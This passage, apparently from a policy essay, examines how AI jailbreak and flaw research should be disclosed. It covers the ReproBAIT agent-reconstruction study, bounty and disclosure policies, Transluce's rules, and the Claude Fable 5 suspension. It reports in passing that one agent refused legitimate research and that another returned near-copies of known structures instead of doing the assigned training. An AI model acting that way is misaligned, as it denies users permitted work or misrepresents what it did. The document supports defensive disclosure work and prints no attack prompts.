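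On these factors, there is a good case for publishing most general methods and sharing prompts privately. Whether to publish a map depends on how hard the model is to break and whether its developer has repaired the failing regions. Some general methods are exceptions, such as the procedure that made suffixes up to five times as universal. Its direct use is to attack models, and a developer could adopt the matching defense without it.

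### When AI agents can rebuild the research

All of these choices assume that withholding part of a study keeps that part from attackers. This is less certain now that coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs over many hours, can reconstruct research from a description. On October 26, 2026, AISI published a test of how well these agents reconstruct biological AI tools, to find out whether developers can still control access to such a tool by withholding its code.

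*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tested whether four agents could rebuild three tools. One tool designs small molecules and has never been open to the public. The other two are ProteinMPNN, which proposes protein sequences that fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. The agents had training data, either the abstract or the full text of the original paper, and 12 hours on one graphics chip, but no internet access. Each agent made three attempts at each tool under each condition, 72 in total.

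The scores compare the rebuilt tool with the original on one measure of performance. A score above 100% means the rebuilt tool did better on that measure, but it isn't necessarily a better tool overall.

| Tool | Mean score, abstract only | Mean score, full paper | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed molecule designer | 100.9% | 99.8% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 |
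| RFdiffusion3 | no clear success | no clear success | $31.24 |

The results for ProteinMPNN suggest that withholding details protects a tool only slightly. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also ran the original training code under the same time limit, which reached 89%. Agents that had seen only the abstract averaged less than five points below that. Claude Opus 5, the best of the four, scored between 99.4% and 102.5% in three attempts with only the abstract. An attacker would keep the best attempt, so the average understates the danger.

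The agents may have remembered some of this rather than worked it out. ProteinMPNN's paper and code have been public since 2022, and an automatic check found signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild it, compared with three of 24 for the molecule designer, whose code was never public. The molecule designer is therefore better evidence of real reconstruction, but its test was easy. The main measure was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, and the original scored so high that there was little room to improve.

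None of the agents clearly reproduced the part of RFdiffusion3 they were asked to rebuild. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 89.5% and 105.3%, but it had mostly returned near-copies of known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% at best, and its designs almost entirely lacked a structural element found in nearly all of the original tool's output. The original training code scored 0% within the same 12 hours, so the agents may have failed because they lacked computing time rather than information.

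Three tools are too few for general conclusions, and the agents rebuilt only selected functions of each. The agents also received the training data, which can be the hardest part to obtain, so Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that controlling access to sensitive data may protect a tool better than withholding code. But others may be able to recreate withheld data. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026) describes how a coding agent helped Lukosiute use public sources to assemble a dataset similar to one that Black and others had withheld from an earlier paper. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black shared a draft with companies and governments and offered to delay publication.

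Machine learning papers are a closer comparison for jailbreak research. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent replicate four papers in twelve runs in total. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent matched all 158 results it targeted. But the agent divided each paper into targets itself, differently from run to run, so the perfect score depends partly on how it divided them. Numerical accuracy also varied. Agents are likely to get better at this work, since some developers now train them for it. For example, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday specifically to replicate papers.

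Withholding data does less to prevent someone from rebuilding a sensitivity map than a biological tool, because anyone who can query the target model can collect the answers the map is built from. Two other differences partly offset this. Querying a hosted model exposes the attacker to monitoring and bans, which the agents in AISI's test didn't face. Repairing the model would also change its answers, so even an attacker who reconstructed the method perfectly couldn't use it to reproduce the old map.

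Agents might refuse to help with an attack. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include Claude Fable 5 in their test, but it refused the task even though the research was legitimate. Such refusals offer limited protection as long as other capable agents comply. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 92.0% on ProteinMPNN when given the full paper, and an attacker can run it without any company monitoring its use.

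Coding agents also change which attackers benefit from a published paper. They let less skilled attackers apply a paper they couldn't have used before, which makes publishing more dangerous. But they also help attackers find flaws without the paper, which makes withholding it less useful. Which effect is larger probably depends on the target. An agent can find jailbreaks in a poorly defended model so easily that secrecy achieves little, but it may still need a hint about where to look in a well-defended one.

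Withholding the code for a mapping method is unlikely to delay a capable attacker for long if the method is clearly described in print. It can still help to withhold the prompts or the location of failures on a well-defended model, because an agent that rebuilds the method must then repeat the search while the model's developer may be watching.

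## Channels and policies for disclosing AI flaws

A researcher who keeps a flaw from the public still has to report it to someone who can fix it. In computer security, the usual process is coordinated disclosure, which researchers and software companies settled on after a long struggle. AI companies have adopted parts of this process, but many exclude jailbreaks.

### How disclosure works for software

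If a researcher discovers that a company's website lets any customer read other customers' messages, the researcher first has to find out whom to tell. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* a dedicated email address or web form, so that reports reach the people who can help fix the problem.

The researcher then describes the flaw in enough detail for the company to reproduce it. The company acknowledges the report, tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a patch. In the meantime the researcher observes an embargo, an agreed period of silence. Once customers have the patch, the researcher can publish the finding and take credit for it. Some companies also pay for reports through bug bounty programs.

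If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can tell all of them and arrange a common publication date. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988.

An embargo needs a time limit, because a company that could prolong it indefinitely would have little reason to hurry. Anthropic aims to share details of the flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is out. HackerOne runs bounty programs for other companies. According to SecurityWeek, its guidelines let a researcher publish after 180 days, as a last resort, if the affected company can't or won't give a disclosure date.

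### Where AI flaws don't fit

Unlike many software flaws, a jailbreak may work on products from several companies, as the 2023 suffixes did, and each company has to repair its own model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, therefore treats universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than bugs in one company's product. A shared embargo has to last until the slowest company finishes its repair. If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of fixing a flaw within 60 days, the chance that all five will do so is only 33%.

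Bounty programs also tend to assume that a flaw has a definite fix. For problems outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers paying a safety bounty if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Unlike a leaking database, a jailbreak often has no such steps, since retraining or a new filter may miss variants of it.

Google has declined to run a disclosure program for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the training program MATS, and Adam Gleave is the head of FAR.AI.

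### What 264 companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned flaws specific to AI.

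The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of these flaws.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (slipping in instructions that the model then follows) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

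The numbers are small because most policies didn't mention most of these flaws. Only 11 policies addressed jailbreaks. At the other companies, a researcher couldn't tell in advance whether anyone wanted a jailbreak report.

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent fully. The first reason makes sense in ordinary computer security, where an attacker harms the company or another customer. But a jailbreaker is the user, and the jailbreak may harm someone who has never used the product. A company that follows this reasoning will accept reports of model extraction, which harms the company itself, and reject reports of a jailbreak that helps somebody commit fraud.

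Five companies excluded AI flaws that nobody could reproduce reliably. A sensitivity map based on repeated queries would partly answer this objection, because it gives a failure rate instead of a single example. It would do less to satisfy the eight companies that wanted proof of a security impact.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents. Most incidents concerned harmful content, whereas the policies concentrated on technical attacks. Journalists and users contribute to the database the incidents came from, so it probably overrepresents failures that anyone can see. The newest policies in the study date from August 2025, and some companies have changed theirs since.

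### The British proposal

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested adapting software vulnerability disclosure for jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. Their post, *From bugs to bypasses*, draws on AISI's experience judging a public contest in attacking AI agents. According to Professional Security, the agencies proposed principles for bounty programs and disclosure programs.

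Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes the agencies' advice on disclosure programs. A developer should state clearly what counts as a bypass and make reports easy to track and reproduce. It should also address the weaknesses it already knows about before inviting outsiders to look for more, or it may spend its time sorting reports of problems its staff had already found. The agencies warned that sorting reports could take considerable effort even then, and that having a program doesn't automatically make a model safer.

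They left some of the hardest questions open. One was how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing what product will use the model. They also asked how companies could cooperate on attacks that work on several models, and how public the programs should be.

### One report for many recipients

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, government agencies, security coordinators and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. Only CERT/CC's form and Anthropic's form on HackerOne did all three. Anthropic's form covered only the company's own systems, and its current bounty policy excludes jailbreaks.

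The forms for reporting AI flaws had from 7 to 53 fields. A researcher whose jailbreak worked on models from four companies might have to fill in four different forms, or search for a contact address where a company had no form. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about the existing channels.

FLARE-AI is a system that lets a researcher write one report for all recipients. The researcher first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the system ends the ordinary process and shows guidance on whom to contact, because possessing such evidence can itself be illegal.

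FLARE-AI requires researchers to fill in only six fields. It converts the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the models the researcher named. The researcher chooses who gets the report, if anyone, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy. It accepts every kind of flaw, including a map of harmless errors, which most bounty programs would reject.

FLARE-AI makes it easier to find the right people to notify, but it doesn't get them to agree on an embargo. If a researcher sends a universal jailbreak to a dozen organizations, any of them could leak it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collections of unpatched flaws could attract attackers. Keeping no central copy reduces that danger, but each recipient still has one. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system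 increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs.

### The terms developers offer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak, and that those that do usually demand a sweeping non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The developers also grade the reports themselves, often by rules outsiders can't see. In one case, in October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI, now SpaceXAI, gives for reporting problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, although a report this serious needed an answer more than most.

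The table compares the terms of five programs in 2026.

| Program | Jailbreaks it accepts | Conditions for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal ones, from researchers it has approved | An NDA covers everything (April terms) |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | None as a rule, with case-by-case exceptions for serious flaws | Not applicable to most jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, biological and other mass-casualty weapons | Universal ones, from researchers it has approved | Only with the company's consent, even after a fix |
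| Anthropic, general bug bounty | None, but it gives an email address for them | Only after the company confirms in writing |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Any, from anyone | No NDA, but the researcher agrees the timing with the company |

The complaint about secrecy is well supported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) states that "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar rule from Anthropic's weapons-related program, which covers even resolved jailbreaks. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, continued silence does little to protect that developer's users, and it may prevent the researcher from warning other companies whose models have the same flaw.

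Anthropic's general bounty policy of May 2026 asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address. This partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak related to weapons, but it is unclear whether the company's promise not to take legal action covers those emails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want programs that run all year. OpenAI (2026) had already made its biology bounty permanent on July 9, when it raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000, but the program remains private.

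They propose that NDAs should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected developer and publish figures on how long repairs take. Under these rules, a researcher could eventually publish an aggregate map but not the prompts behind it.

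### The report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic opened its cyber program after a jailbreak report led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report, and on June 12, three days after the model's release, it ordered export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

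Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but its view that the jailbreak was minor has some outside support. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security executive who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and had seen a copy of Amazon's findings. She described the prompts as designed to support defensive work.

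Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view over Google's on how long a repair takes, at least for a narrow jailbreak. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, a drawback that software patches don't usually have. A filter against a universal jailbreak would have to cover many more kinds of request, and might block many more harmless ones.

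The government had no agreed standard for deciding how serious the report was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from 0 to 4. It combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker can get hold of it

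A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the Amazon finding would presumably have received a 0.

A technique that is already public gets the full score for availability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get 0. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating without changing what it does, and a detailed map might have the same effect on the jailbreaks it points to. The new scale also lets the company raise the rating if no quick fix exists, whereas two companies in the policies that Piao and colleagues studied gave the lack of a fix as a reason to exclude a flaw.

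### Transluce's two classes of flaw

Outside evaluators also need disclosure rules, since they may find flaws in many companies' models. The most detailed recent example is the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, last updated on August 27, 2026. Under this policy, Transluce normally tells developers about security vulnerabilities before publishing them, but it may publish behavioral flaws without warning.

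To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and pass three tests:

1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
2. Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Traditional security flaws generally qualify. Transluce also includes a small minority of weaknesses in models' safeguards. These either relate to high-priority dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or are broad enough to be used for such purposes. It gives universal jailbreaks as an example.

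Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before the public, and may also tell other developers whose models might have the same one. For publicly available systems, it will usually wait no more than 60 days before publishing, but it can agree to a longer delay if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the vulnerability.

Behavioral flaws include flattery, manipulation, deception and hate speech, as well as a model's ability to detect testing. Transluce decides case by case whether to publish them and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix exists or the problem is scientifically unsolved, and whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw during a reasonable delay. It also considers whether secrecy would protect the public, or whether publication would let customers choose safer products without helping malicious actors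 much. Transluce sets no fixed time limit because it doesn't promise any advance notice.

Transluce's policy has several exceptions. Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially about open-weight models that nobody can patch. It may withhold some attack strings even from the developer, so that it can later check whether a repair covers the whole weakness or only the reported examples. It may give no warning to companies that retaliate against researchers or that have no reasonable disclosure policy with legal protection. It may also sign an NDA in return for special access to a model, which could override the rest of the policy. In those cases, the secrecy that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize could return.

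The policy follows from the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in independent evaluations. If that is all it requires, two evaluators could both comply while giving developers very different amounts of time.

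### What a 60-day limit does

A deadline pressures the developer to repair the flaw, but if the developer misses it, publication gives the flaw to more attackers. Suppose again that, out of 100 attackers, ten would find a flaw on their own and 50 could use it after publication. If the developer repairs the flaw on day 40, before publication, ten attackers have had 40 days each to use it, or 400 attacker-days.

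Now suppose that the repair takes 100 days and the evaluator publishes on day 60:

10 × 60 + 50 × 40 = 2,600 attacker-days

If the evaluator had waited for the repair, the total would have been 1,000. The deadline therefore helps in this case only if the developer would otherwise have taken more than 260 days to make the repair.

This favors a flexible deadline, which Transluce allows, for developers that are really working on a repair. It also favors publishing a general description of the flaw on day 60 but keeping the prompts private, so that far fewer than 50 attackers can use it. But one late repair doesn't show whether the policy works, since the prospect of publication may speed up repairs in every other case.

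### Three findings under the policy

Transluce doesn't discuss sensitivity maps by name, but its tests can be applied to the kinds of finding described in earlier sections.

| Finding | Likely class | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak of a hosted model | Security vulnerability | Developer first, publication usually within 60 days, dangerous details withheld |
| Aggregate failure map of a weak model | Behavioral flaw | Publication, with or without warning |
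| Aggregate failure map of a strong model | Security vulnerability if it leads to severe failures | Developer first, possibly a coarser public version |
| Harmless prompt sensitivity | Behavioral flaw | Publication without warning |

A universal jailbreak is the easiest to classify because Transluce names it as a security vulnerability. The third test could still be a problem, because a developer might argue that no specific fix exists. A strict reading would then class the most dangerous jailbreaks as behavioral flaws, which carry no promise of advance notice. Transluce evidently doesn't intend this, and its exception for harmful information would let it withhold the details. That exception would also apply to a jailbreak of an open-weight model.

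The class of an aggregate map depends on the model. The "Manifold of Failure" map of Llama-3-8B shows failures almost everywhere, so it gives an attacker little help and may lead customers to avoid the model. This fits Transluce's reasons for publishing behavioral flaws. If a map of a well-defended model showed only five failing cells, all concerning biological weapons, it could save an attacker nearly all of the search. The developer could also address those five cells specifically. Such a map would probably pass all three tests, even if it contained no prompts.

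GPT-2's trouble with "the keys" and Llama-3.3-70B's mistake when two card suits are swapped are reproducible but harmless sensitivities. They fail the second test because they give malicious actors no meaningful help. Warning the developer would be little more than a courtesy.

A sensitivity can look harmless and still belong in the security class. The glitch tokens of 2023 were easy to reproduce and could be fixed with a specific repair. Whether they pass the second test depends on how seriously one takes the risk that someone would use them to disrupt products built on GPT-3. Under Transluce's policy, OpenAI would have had a good claim to be told about them first.

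### What the law requires and protects

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report incidents, and Longpre and colleagues describe it as applying to high-risk AI systems. They define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, so a jailbreak that a researcher has found but nobody has misused is a flaw rather than an incident. The article doesn't require outside researchers to report anything.

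A U.S. executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic lists joining the clearinghouse as one of its commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5*, which suggests that its participation is voluntary. The company has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

Researchers' protection comes mostly from safe harbors, which are companies' promises, typically not to take legal action against people who follow their rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of those that don't. Anthropic offers one in its general bounty policy, but Anthropic decides whether a researcher has acted in good faith. A company can't make this promise on behalf of prosecutors or another developer whose model has the same flaw.

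Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that jailbreakers break developers' usage policies by trying to get harmful answers, and that a safe harbor may not clearly protect them if the program excludes jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues call safe harbors for good-faith researchers "essential" in their advice to policymakers, which suggests that the law does not already protect these researchers reliably.

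The law may also discourage developers from answering reports. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that written records of a model's risks could later help people sue the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason to leave reports unacknowledged. The incentive is probably limited, since a court might judge a company even more harshly for ignoring a clear warning.

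### The jailbreak Pliny withheld

The jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator usually posts his work publicly. In June 2026, shortly after the release of Claude Fable 5, he posted what he said was a way around its safeguards. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic disputed this, and lists the claim, the denial and a later government directive as the strongest confirmed facts. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model.

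In July, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but withheld it, citing a fear of "model bans". He was probably thinking of the suspension of Fable 5 a few weeks earlier. If so, the fear was reasonable, because a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor had led to every user losing access to the model for more than two weeks, and a universal one might provoke a stronger response. Reporting it privately might not have prevented a ban either, given Anthropic's promise to pass significant jailbreaks on to the government.

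The announcement alone is weak evidence that the jailbreak was universal, partly because "universal" has no fixed threshold. OpenAI's biology bounty requires one prompt that gets answers to all five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation, while FAR.AI uses a 75% threshold. A jailbreaker can prove such a claim without publishing the method by using it on questions an independent tester chooses and showing the tester the answers. There is no public record of such a test of Pliny's jailbreak, or of a developer confirming or fixing it.

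If Pliny told neither the developer nor the public about the jailbreak, anyone else who discovers it can use it until the developer finds it independently or happens to fix it. He could have reported a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 through Anthropic's program without signing an NDA. To report a biological jailbreak of an OpenAI model through that company's bounty, he would have needed its approval and, under the April terms, would have had to agree to confidentiality.
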